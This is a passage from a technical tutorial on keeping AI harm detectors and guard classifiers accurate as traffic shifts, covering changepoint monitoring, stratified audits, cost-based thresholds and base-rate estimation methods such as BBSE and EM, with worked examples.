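An operator who has other reasons to believe in prior shift can use it to build a faster monitor. Evans and G'Sell (2020), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, have in mind a dengue outbreak, where more patients have the disease but the symptoms are the same as ever. Under that assumption, the detector's probability s for an item is all that is needed to calculate how much more likely the item is after the change than before it. For a rise in the base rate from 1% to 10%, this likelihood ratio is

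λ = 9.09s + 0.91.

An item that is certainly harmful has a ratio of 10, and one that is certainly harmless has a ratio of 0.91. The monitor multiplies the ratios as items arrive, resets the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1, and raises an alarm when it passes a set level. About 24 harmless items cancel out one harmful item. If the new base rate is unknown, the method averages over a range of possible values. The probabilities must be reasonably well calibrated for the old traffic. The students' coursework would set off this monitor just as a real increase in attacks would.

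### A labelled audit

The operator needs labels from the new traffic to find out what has changed. If 1% of requests are harmful, a simple random sample of 400 would include about four harmful ones, so most of the labels would be wasted. Wu and Resnick recommend using the detector's scores to choose what to label. The operator divides the traffic into score bands and samples at random within each, taking more from bands that are rare but likely to contain harmful items.

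Suppose the operator in the coursework example does this with 400 labels, half of them above the threshold of 2.33. The last column is the share of harmful items found in each band multiplied by the number of requests in that band.

| Score | Requests | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 75,800 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2.33 | 14,300 | 100 | 1 | 143 |
| Above 2.33 | 9,900 | 200 | 18 | 891 |

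The estimated total is 1,034 harmful requests in 100,000, so the base rate is still about 1%.

The operator can now compare the calibration curve and the class-conditional distributions with those of the old traffic. Of the items above the threshold, 48% used to be harmful, and a tenfold rise in the base rate alone would have raised that to 91%. The audit found 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 14%, which rules out both a stable calibration curve and a pure prior shift. The change is in the class-conditional distribution of harmless traffic. The detector now flags about 9,009 of 98,966 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 9.1%, up from 1%. Estimated recall is 891/1,034, or 86%, which is close to the old 90%.

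Without the weighting, the estimated false-positive rate would be 48% instead of 9.1%, because 182 of the 381 harmless items in the labelled sample lie above the threshold. The estimated recall would be 95%, because 18 of the 19 harmful items lie above it. Wu and Resnick warn that oversampling high scores distorts both class-conditional distributions. The operator therefore has to rebuild them from the share of harmful items in each score band and the number of requests there.

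The audit also leaves recall very uncertain. Finding no harmful requests among 100 in the lowest band is compatible with a true share of almost 3%, or over 2,200 of the band's 75,800 requests. If there were that many, recall would be below 30%. To lower the upper limit for that band to 0.1%, the operator would have to label about 3,000 of its requests and find none harmful. With a few hundred labels, it is therefore much easier to detect a change in harmless traffic than to detect a new kind of attack that scores low.

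Neyman allocation, one of the sampling plans that Wu and Resnick suggest, does not solve this problem. It assigns labels to each band in proportion to the band's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. If the old shares of harmful items are used to estimate those standard deviations, about three quarters of the labels go above the threshold and only 8% go below a score of 1. That is efficient if low-scoring items are still as harmless as they were, but this is one thing the audit is meant to check. Reserving a fixed number of labels for low scores is safer.

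Reviewers can also relabel a sample of old items under the current rules to tell a change of policy from a change of traffic. If the new labels match the old ones, the rules and the way reviewers apply them have not changed, and the cause is a change in what users send.

### What DetectShift tests

*A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) describes DetectShift, a method that replaces the comparison by eye with formal tests. It needs labelled samples from both periods, and tests separately for changes in the joint distribution p(x, y), the items p(x), the base rate p(y), the items within each class p(x|y), and the labels given the items p(y|x).

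It measures every change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new data are under the new distribution than under the old one. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it splits up in the same two ways as the joint distribution:

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y).

For the three cases with 500 high scores, the values are as follows.

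| Cause | Items | Labels given items | Base rate | Items within each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Covariate shift | 0.22 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Concept shift | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.41 |

An operator can compute only the first column without labels, and it is the same in every row. The operator can identify prior shift and covariate shift from the zeros in the other columns.

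Polo and colleagues estimate these quantities by training a classifier to tell old items from new ones. To get p-values for the joint distribution, the items and the base rate, they shuffle the old and new tags across all items. For the items within each class, they shuffle the tags separately among harmful and harmless items. For the labels given the items, they fit a model of p(y|x), draw artificial labels from it, and check whether the real labels fit the items worse than the artificial ones. The first four tests keep false alarms at the chosen rate. The fifth does so only approximately, depending on how good the fitted model is.

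DetectShift was tested on images and product reviews divided between an old and a new dataset so that only the mix of classes differed. It correctly found every kind of change except one in the items within each class. That experiment used 30,000 examples, however. With a few hundred labels the tests will miss many real changes, so a non-significant result from a small audit is weak evidence that a distribution has stayed the same. The tests also assume random samples from each period, so an operator whose audit oversampled high scores needs to draw a separate random sample for them.

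## Setting the threshold when the share of harmful content is known

If an audit points to pure prior shift, the ROC curve is unchanged and the operator needs only the new base rate, which may come from the audit or from an estimate that doesn't use labels. Whether the threshold should then move depends on what the operator wants it to achieve.

### Correcting the probabilities

Write π for the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an item x is harmful:

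odds of harm = [p(x|harmful) / p(x|harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the item is among harmful content than among harmless content. Prior shift leaves it alone. Dividing the equation for the new traffic by the one for the old traffic therefore cancels it:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

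Suppose a company trains a detector on data that are half harmful and then deploys it where 0.1% of requests are harmful. The prior odds of harm fall from 1 to 1/999, so every item's odds fall by a factor of 999. An item that had a 99.9% chance of being harmful at the training share now has a 50% chance, and one that had a 99% chance now has a 9% chance.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives the correction for any number of classes. The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) had already proved the two-class version. Both results assume a pure prior shift.

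Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 examples from each of two artificial classes and applied it to test sets with other proportions. When the first class made up 10% of a test set, correcting for the new proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%, which removed about two fifths of the errors. The correction had no effect when the two classes were still equally common.

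The correction adds the same constant to every item's log-odds. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a system that predicts antibiotic resistance, uses this additive form to let a hospital enter its local resistance rate without retraining the model. Adding a constant doesn't change how items are ranked, so with two classes the correction is equivalent to moving the threshold, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes.

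The formula also needs the old base rate, which is the harmful share of the data used to fit the probabilities. A general-purpose model that classifies content from instructions alone has no such data. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) substitutes an "implicit prior", the model's average prediction on a development set. On a hate-speech dataset, the implicit prior differed from the true mix of classes by 23 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An operator with some labels can avoid the problem by calibrating the scores on a sample whose harmful share is known and using that share as the old base rate.

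The new base rate alone does not determine the correction because, as Tasche points out, many different maps give probabilities with the right average. For example, if the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, an operator might multiply every probability by 10, but that would turn 30% into 300%. The odds formula turns 30% into 82%, which is correct if the change is a prior shift.

An easy check on the correction is to average the corrected probabilities. If the change is a prior shift and the old probabilities were accurate, the average should match the new base rate. In the coursework example, where harmless student requests score like attacks, the base rate is still about 1%, so the formula changes nothing. But the detector's probabilities now average about 7%, so the operator can tell that the correction does not apply.

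### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a false alarm costs c_FA, a miss costs c_miss and a correct decision costs nothing. If an item is harmful with probability p, flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_FA on average, and letting it through costs p × c_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss).

Elkan's general version also covers correct decisions that carry a loss. If every flag, right or wrong, takes one unit of a reviewer's time, and a miss is as bad as losing 101 units, the threshold is 1/101. The threshold would be the same if correct flags took no time and a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

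The base rate does not appear in this threshold because the probability p already reflects it. It does appear when the operator works with raw scores. The rule is then to flag an item if its likelihood ratio exceeds

K = (c_FA / c_miss) × (1 − π) / π,

and for the example detector this means a score above 1.805 + ln(K)/3.61.

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. At a base rate of 50%, K is 0.01 and the best threshold is 0.53. The detector then flags 30% of harmless items and misses 0.1% of harmful ones, which is a reasonable trade at that base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, K is 9.99 and the best threshold is 2.44. The detector then flags 0.7% of harmless items and misses 12% of harmful ones.

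A threshold tuned on a balanced test set can produce far too many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Of 100,000 requests at a 0.1% base rate, 100 are harmful. If a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, keeping the balanced-set threshold of 0.53 gives about 29,800 false alarms and almost no misses, for a total loss of about 29,800. Raising the threshold to 2.44 gives about 730 false alarms and 12 misses, for a total loss of about 1,940, roughly one-fifteenth as much. Switching the detector off would give a loss of 10,000, so the old threshold is about three times as bad as having no detector.

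If the detector reports probabilities fitted to balanced data, the operator can correct them for the known share of harmful content and keep the threshold at 1/101, or about 0.01. Leaving the probabilities uncorrected and raising the threshold to 0.91 flags the same items.

The operator's estimate of the base rate need not be exact. If the true rate is 0.1% but the operator believes it is 0.2%, the expected loss is only about 8% higher than with the best threshold. If the operator believes it is 1%, the expected loss is twice as high as with the best threshold.

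Rebalancing the training data is a common alternative to moving the threshold. Elkan gives the formula but argues that rebalancing has little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree methods that were standard at the time. He recommends training on the data as they are and making decisions from the resulting probabilities. If the probabilities are poor but the ranking is good, he suggests finding the threshold by experiment. Modern harm detectors learn differently, but they don't need retraining for a prior shift alone either, provided the ranking is good enough for the operator's goal.

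The weights given to false alarms and missed attacks can already reflect the base rate. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, partly because attacks are very rare. These weights apply to error rates, so the seriousness they imply for a single miss depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, they imply that one miss is as bad as about 100 false alarms, and at 1%, about 10. An operator who kept the same weights while attacks became ten times as common would be treating each missed attack as a tenth as serious.

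Many guard models run at a default threshold of 0.5, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had their highest F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, at a threshold of about 0.1. Precision depends on the base rate, so the best threshold for that benchmark's mix of prompts is not necessarily the best for a chatbot's traffic.

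### Budgets, review capacity and precision targets

An operator with a false-positive budget does not need a new threshold after a pure prior shift. Anthropic's classifiers for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons use a budget of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If nearly all of those are harmless, this in effect limits the false-positive rate. More attacks of the familiar kinds would not change how often the classifiers flag harmless conversations.

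Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that error rates also stay fixed within groups whose base rates change by different amounts. For example, if a detector has the same error rates in two languages and attacks increase in only one, its error rates stay equal, but it will flag more of the traffic in that language.

Keeping the same budget still implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The example detector's threshold of 2.33 is the best choice at a base rate of 1% if a miss is as bad as 15 false alarms, and at 0.1% if a miss is as bad as 150. An operator whose view of the two mistakes has not changed would want to move the threshold, even though the budget allows it to stay.

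A limit on the number of flags, unlike a limit on false positives, forces the threshold up when harmful content becomes more common. Suppose reviewers can handle 1.89% of all traffic, which is what the example detector flags at a base rate of 1%. If the base rate rises to 10%, the threshold must rise to about 4.49 to keep the queue the same length. Almost every flag is then correct, but recall falls from 90% to 19%. The detector still ranks items as well as before, so the operator needs more reviewers or an automatic response to the highest scores.

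Precision targets require a new threshold whenever the base rate falls. To reach a precision of P, the detector must satisfy

recall / false-positive rate ≥ [P / (1 − P)] × [(1 − π) / π].

For 50% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, the ratio of recall to false positive rate must be at least 999. The example detector reaches this ratio at a threshold of 3.21, where recall is about 65%. The table compares this threshold with the others, all at a base rate of 0.1% and with a miss counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

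| Goal | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision | Cost per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost at a 50% base rate | 0.53 | 30% | 99.9% | 0.3% | 29,800 |
| 1% false-positive budget | 2.33 | 1% | 90% | 8% | 2,000 |
| Lowest cost at a 0.1% base rate | 2.44 | 0.7% | 88% | 11% | 1,940 |
| 50% precision | 3.21 | 0.07% | 65% | 50% | 3,500 |

The 50% precision target results in almost twice the loss of the best threshold because it lets another 22 harmful requests through. A threshold can therefore be right even when its precision is low. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, it makes sense to review about eight harmless requests for every harmful one caught. If the system blocks flagged requests automatically, a false alarm is probably worse than a short review, so the best threshold is higher.

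Some detectors cannot meet a precision target at any threshold. The detector that gives its top score to 3% of harmless items and 60% of harmful ones has a recall only 20 times its false-positive rate at that score. If 0.1% of items are harmful, its precision there is 2%.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors meant to catch AI agents hijacked by malicious instructions. Where the test sets also included normal sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

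They then tested several detectors themselves on synthetic records of agents' tool calls. One was a logistic regression that used tool names and features such as session length, and it had an AUROC of 0.879. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of other sessions. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so precision was about 80%. At a 2% attack rate, the same error rates give a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, precision is 0.4%.

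Part of the problem is that the threshold favours recall. Averaged over the whole range of recall, the detector's precision at a 2% attack rate is 23%, so a stricter threshold would raise precision but miss more attacks. A better ranking also helps. A neural network that processed the tool calls in order had an AUROC of 0.936 and, at its own threshold, 24% precision and 68% recall.

Precision depends on the kind of harmless traffic as well as the base rate. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless traffic were ordinary and 3.9% if all of it resembled attacks. The 7.6% figure assumes the test set's mix, in which 27% of harmless sessions were designed to resemble attacks. An operator therefore needs to measure the false-positive rate on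 the service's own harmless traffic before using the base rate to predict precision.

A detector for financial announcements provides a direct test of such a prediction. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) used a rule that looks for large price movements in stock-index futures, and checked its detections against official announcement dates. Across three sets of candidate dates, precision was 100% when every date had a real announcement, 91% when 82% did, and 18.3% when 10.5% did.

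Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5% precision on the third set. Bayes' rule, with a false-positive rate of 36.1%, predicted 17.7%. Huang and colleagues calculated this using the recall they had measured on the third set, which was lower than on the first, so it was not a pure forecast. With the first set's 90% recall, the formula would have predicted 23%, still far closer to the actual precision than 95.5%.

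The high false-positive rate came from a scaling error in the detection rule. The error could not show up in the first set, which had no false dates to flag, so any detector would have had perfect precision on it. Similarly, a harm detector tested only on attacks can appear flawless and still flag a third of ordinary requests.

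## Estimating the share of harmful content without labels

If the score distributions for harmful and for harmless content have not changed, an operator can estimate the new base rate from the scores of unlabelled traffic, which is faster than an audit. The simplest method uses only the flag rate. Other methods use the whole distribution of scores, which can give a more precise estimate but often requires calibrated probabilities.

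### From flag rate to base rate

Prior shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged, and a frozen detector always gives the same item the same score. For any range A of scores,

P(score in A | y) = the sum of p(x|y) over all items x that score in A.

Neither the items in this sum nor their probabilities have changed, so the total hasn't either. If A is everything above the threshold, the total is recall for harmful items and the false-positive rate for harmless ones. Both rates therefore carry over from old labelled data to new traffic, and the flag rate mixes them in proportion to the base rate π:

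flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate.

Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Suppose the example detector starts to flag 5.45% of traffic. The base rate is then (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.05, or 5%. In 100,000 requests, that means 4,500 correct flags, 950 false alarms and 500 misses.

The flag rate is close to the base rate here only because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. At a base rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag 1.09% of traffic, about eleven times the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the base rate at which the bias changes direction. For the example detector, this is 9.1%, above which the flag rate is lower than the base rate.

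Lee and colleagues trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. The formula is still in common use. For instance, *AuAu* (2026) applies it to a classifier that counts authoritarian answers from language models.

The derivation requires a slightly weaker assumption than prior shift. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) assumes only that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, and calls this the weak prior probability shift assumption. Attackers could reword their requests without invalidating the estimate, as long as the new wordings produce the same distribution of scores as the old ones.

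An operator can also replace the flag with another number calculated from the item, such as its probability of harm. Vaz and colleagues call the resulting formulas ratio estimators. For the example detector, probabilities fitted at a 1% base rate average about 0.3% among harmless items and 68% among harmful ones. If the average over new traffic is 3.7%, the base rate is (3.7 − 0.3) / (68 − 0.3), which is again 5%.

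### Several categories of harm

Many guards sort content into categories. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, handle any number of them with a method called Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE). Suppose a guard labels every request as harmless, fraud or violence, and has these rates on held-out data:

| True category | Labelled harmless | Labelled fraud | Labelled violence |
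|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Fraud | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Violence | 10% | 20% | 70% |

If the guard now labels 4.54% of requests as fraud and 2.74% as violence, the true shares h (harmless), f (fraud) and v (violence) satisfy

0.01h + 0.80f + 0.20v = 0.0454,

0.01h + 0.10f + 0.70v = 0.0274,

h + f + v = 1.

The solution is 94% harmless, 4% fraud and 2% violence.

BBSE writes these equations with matrices. Let C be the joint confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of held-out items that have true category j and that the detector labels i. Let μ be the list of shares that the detector gives each label in the new traffic. The method solves

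w = C⁻¹μ,

where w contains the ratio of each category's new share to its old one. For the example detector, with held-out data that are 1% harmful, w is 5 for harmful items and 0.96 for harmless ones.

The method assumes that the change is a pure prior shift, that every category in the new traffic also appears in the held-out data, and that the matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if recall differs from the false-positive rate. The detector can be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated. Lipton and colleagues show that, under the three assumptions, the true shares have changed if and only if the shares of the detector's labels have changed.

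They also bound the error. With n labelled items, m unlabelled items and k categories, the estimate ŵ satisfies, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where c is a constant and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of C. The squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to the two sample sizes, and a detector that confuses categories has a small σ and a large error. Even for a perfect detector, σ is only as large as the rarest category's share of the held-out data.

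The bound applies once n exceeds 80 log n / σ². For the example detector, that means about 16 million labels if 1% of the held-out items are harmful, but about 3,300 if half are. These worst-case figures are far higher than an operator would need in practice, but they show why it helps to add harmful items to the held-out data. Doing so does not bias the estimate, because recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one class.

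Inverting a matrix estimated from few labels can magnify its errors. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant called Regularized Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS), which adds a penalty for moving w away from 1. The penalty makes the estimate less noisy but pulls it towards the old shares.

This pull can be strong when harmful content is rare, because a rise from 1% to 5% means a w of 5. If an operator measures both the mismatch and the penalty as squared distances and requires the shares to sum to 1, a penalty weight of 0.0001 lowers the example detector's estimate from 5% to about 3.5%. With one rare harmful class, I expect the plain formula, reported with an interval that reflects the real uncertainty, to work better than a penalised one.

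### Maximum likelihood

The flag rate ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Maximum likelihood uses every score, and looks for the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. Saerens and colleagues, who derived the correction for a known base rate, also gave a procedure for finding an unknown one, called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Start from the old base rate.
2. Correct every item's probability of harm for the current estimate of the base rate, using the odds formula.
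3. Average the corrected probabilities, and take the result as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the example detector reports only whether it flagged an item. At the old base rate of 1%, a flagged item has a 47.6% chance of being harmful, and an unflagged item has a 0.10% chance. If the detector flags 5.45% of new traffic, the first average is 0.0545 × 47.6% + 0.9455 × 0.10%, or 2.69%.

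| Pass | Assumed base rate | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 47.6% | 0.10% | 2.69% |
| 2 | 2.69% | 71.3% | 0.28% | 4.15% |
| 3 | 4.15% | 79.6% | 0.44% | 4.75% |

Two more passes give 4.93% and 4.98%, and the estimates converge to 5%, the same answer as the flag-rate formula. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the log-likelihood is concave, so it has no lower peak where the procedure could get stuck.

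### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

The flag-rate formula uses error rates measured on labelled data, but EM relies on the detector's probabilities being accurate. Suppose the example detector is overconfident and gives flagged items an 80% probability of being harmful instead of 47.6%. EM would then estimate a base rate of 5.8% instead of 5%. On the old traffic, where nothing has changed, it would estimate 1.9% instead of 1%.

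Alexandari and colleagues correct the second error by setting the old base rate to the average probability the detector gives on held-out data, which is 1.6% in this example. They prove that EM then estimates no change when there is none. But the estimate can still be wrong when the base rate does change. When the true base rate rises from 1% to 5%, the estimate rises by a factor of 3.4 instead of 5.

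A better remedy is to calibrate the detector first, and the choice of method matters. Temperature scaling often leaves probabilities that are too high or too low on average. Alexandari and colleagues add a constant for each class, which they call bias correction. With two classes, the result is an older method called Platt scaling:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

The operator fits a and b to held-out labels by minimising the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. At the best fit, the average predicted probability of harm equals the share of harmful items in the held-out data, so the operator can use either value as the old base rate.

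Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, show how much calibration matters. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and changed the mix of classes in the test data. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated w, multiplied by 1,000, for their most severe shift and 2,500 held-out images. LEIP is their method. Vector scaling extends bias correction by giving each class a multiplier as well as a constant.

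| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Without calibration, EM had more than twice the error of RLLS, but with vector scaling it had less than a quarter of RLLS's error. Alexandari and colleagues likewise found that EM with bias-corrected calibration outperformed BBSE and RLLS on handwritten digits, photographs and scans of diabetic patients' eyes.

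The two teams disagree about how to estimate the old base rate when calibration is poor. Alexandari and colleagues found that using the share of examples labeled harmful could make EM's results worse than no correction, whereas Zhang and colleagues got better results with that share than with the average predicted probability. An operator who calibrates with a constant term can avoid choosing between the two estimates.

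### What the likelihood gains

Garg and colleagues found that maximum likelihood with calibrated scores had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix methods, and the gap was widest for large shifts. To find out why, they ran maximum likelihood with only the predicted class of each item, as in the hand calculation above, and its error was about the same as that of BBSE. The advantage must therefore come from the finer information in the scores.

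Their theory explains when this advantage disappears. Maximum likelihood approaches the true shares if the probabilities are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. Collecting more unlabelled traffic reduces one part of its error but not the part that depends on miscalibration, so the estimate from a badly calibrated detector can be very stable but wrong.

*Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* emphasises that the precision of the estimated share depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on using maximum likelihood. For a detector as accurate as the example, if the operator knows both score distributions exactly, counting flags takes about 10% more traffic than maximum likelihood to reach the same precision at a base rate of 5%, and about 60% more at 1%. Unlabelled traffic is usually plentiful, so this reduction in traffic may not justify the risk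 of miscalibration that comes with maximum likelihood.

### Matching histograms

A histogram of scores contains more information than the flag rate and does not need calibrated probabilities. The operator divides the scores into bins and uses labelled data to find what share of each class falls in each bin. This gives one histogram per class. As in the prior-shift check by Vaz and colleagues, the operator then searches for the mixture of these two histograms that comes closest to the histogram of new scores. The harmful share of that mixture is the estimate, while the prior-shift check uses the gap that remains. With two bins that meet at the threshold, the method reduces to the flag-rate formula.

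More bins preserve more information. In a synthetic test, Garg and colleagues found that the error fell as the number of bins rose. But they used the true probabilities in that test, and they warn that with a fixed amount of labelled data, more bins could lead to overfitting.

Igiraneza and colleagues address this with Precise Quantifier, a Bayesian method that estimates the bin shares and the base rate together, so a bin with few labelled items makes the interval wider. They recommend bins with equal numbers of labelled items, which they found more robust to biased scores than bins of equal width. Their intervals were narrower than those of existing methods when the classifier was accurate and the labelled set was large relative to the unlabelled one, but moderation usually has few labels and much more unlabelled traffic.

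A guard with many categories can use the method from *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025), which combines a Bayesian version of BBSE with a graph that links similar categories. Linked categories share information, which helps with rare ones. The method's intervals also account for uncertainty in the confusion matrix, which Kimura criticises BBSE and RLLS for leaving out.

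### Estimating on a stream

These methods all work on a batch of traffic. The easiest way to follow a changing base rate is to repeat the estimate on a sliding window, such as the last day. EM also has an online form. After each item, the operator corrects its probability for the current estimate π and moves the estimate slightly towards the result:

new π = π + γ × (corrected probability − π).

A large step size γ gives a fast but noisy estimate. Suppose the base rate jumps from 1% to 5%. With γ = 0.001, the example detector's estimate moves about two thirds of the way to 5% in 1,400 items, then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. With γ = 0.0001, the estimate needs ten times as many items to move that far but fluctuates a third as much.

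Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, build a more elaborate version. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible sets of class shares before any data are observed. An earlier method required the distribution's parameters to be equal across classes, but Hu and Barria update each parameter separately, along with the shares. Their online version does a fixed amount of computation per item, and a constant controls the tradeoff between speed and accuracy.

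The online version was less accurate than the batch version. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the KL divergence between the true and estimated shares was 0.053 for the batch version and 0.082 for the online one. BBSE, which could use the whole test set at once, scored 0.069. An operator who can store a day's scores therefore has little reason to process them one at a time.

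Zhang and colleagues' LEIP also updates the estimate item by item, but it needs the whole batch before it can start. It first counts the predicted classes of the items the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the rest from most to least confident, using the class shares counted so far to correct each item's probabilities and adding the item's most likely class to the count. A final pass repeats the correction for every item.

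LEIP had the lowest error in the CIFAR-10 results with bias-corrected calibration, but it may be less suited to harm detection. It counts each item's most likely class without correcting for misclassifications, and when harmful items are rare, more of them are classified as harmless than harmless items are classified as harmful. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities and unlimited traffic, it would estimate a base rate of roughly 0.75% for the example detector when the true rate is 1%.

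### Evidence from images and from moderation

Most tests of these estimators use image sets with artificially resampled classes. Researchers typically draw random class shares from a Dirichlet distribution and select test images to match, so every test is a pure prior shift. The results measure how well the estimators handle noise and miscalibration, but not how often real traffic satisfies their main assumption. The image sets also have ten or more classes, whereas a harm detector often has two, one of which is very rare.

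*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to measure harmful content on live traffic. Each day, the system draws a random sample in which widely seen and risky items are more likely to be chosen, then weights the results to correct for this. A language model labels the sample, which was about 15 times faster than human review and cost less than a tenth as much.

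The language model makes mistakes too, so the flag-rate formula applies to its labels. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 0.19% of views. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected figure but apply the formula once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. They estimate the labeller's error rates on samples of current traffic, so they do not have to assume that old rates still hold. For an operator with the budget, this is safer than relying on the detector's old recall.

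### Choosing an estimator and an interval

The operator first sets aside labelled items that were not used to train the detector or choose its threshold. These should be random samples of the harmless and harmful content in real traffic, scored by the current version of the detector. Suppose the operator has 1,000 harmless and 200 harmful items.

The flag-rate formula is a sensible default when there is one harmful class, and BBSE is a sensible default when there are several. An operator with enough labels for a good calibration curve can also match histograms or run EM after Platt scaling. Under a pure prior shift, these methods should agree to within their sampling error. A larger disagreement is a reason to audit the traffic before using any of the estimates.

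The interval has to include uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the flag rate. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the flag-rate estimate. Write F for the flag rate among n unlabelled items, f for the false-positive rate measured on m₀ harmless items, and r for recall measured on m₁ harmful ones. Then

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)².

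The standard deviation of the estimate is the square root of this variance, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations on each side. With 100,000 unlabelled requests and the held-out items above, an estimate of 5% has an interval of about 4.3% to 5.7%. An estimate of 1% has an interval of about 0.3% to 1.7%, which is too wide to reliably detect a doubling of the share.

In the second case, 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, so more unlabelled traffic would hardly help. To narrow the interval to ±0.2 percentage points, the operator would need about 16,000 labelled harmless items. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, such as ten items per class, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. With a detector like this one, ten harmless items would usually contain no false positives, so the pilot would have to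 be much larger.

Counting with a stricter threshold than the one used for flagging makes the estimate more precise without more labels. At a threshold of 3.09 (0.1% false positives, 70% recall), the interval around an estimate of 1% shrinks from 0.7 to about 0.3 percentage points on each side. The improvement is real, but the 0.3 figure is rough because only about one of the 1,000 harmless items would score above the threshold.

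The bootstrap gives an interval for any of the estimators:

1. Resample the held-out harmless items and the held-out harmful items separately, with replacement.
2. Resample the unlabelled traffic in the same way.
3. Repeat the whole estimate, including any calibration or binning.
4. Do this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a similar procedure to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise the same points. It resamples whole papers instead of individual pairs of comments, since comments on the same paper are related. A moderation team should likewise resample whole accounts, since one user can send hundreds of similar requests. If the flag rate falls below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative share, which the paper sets to zero.

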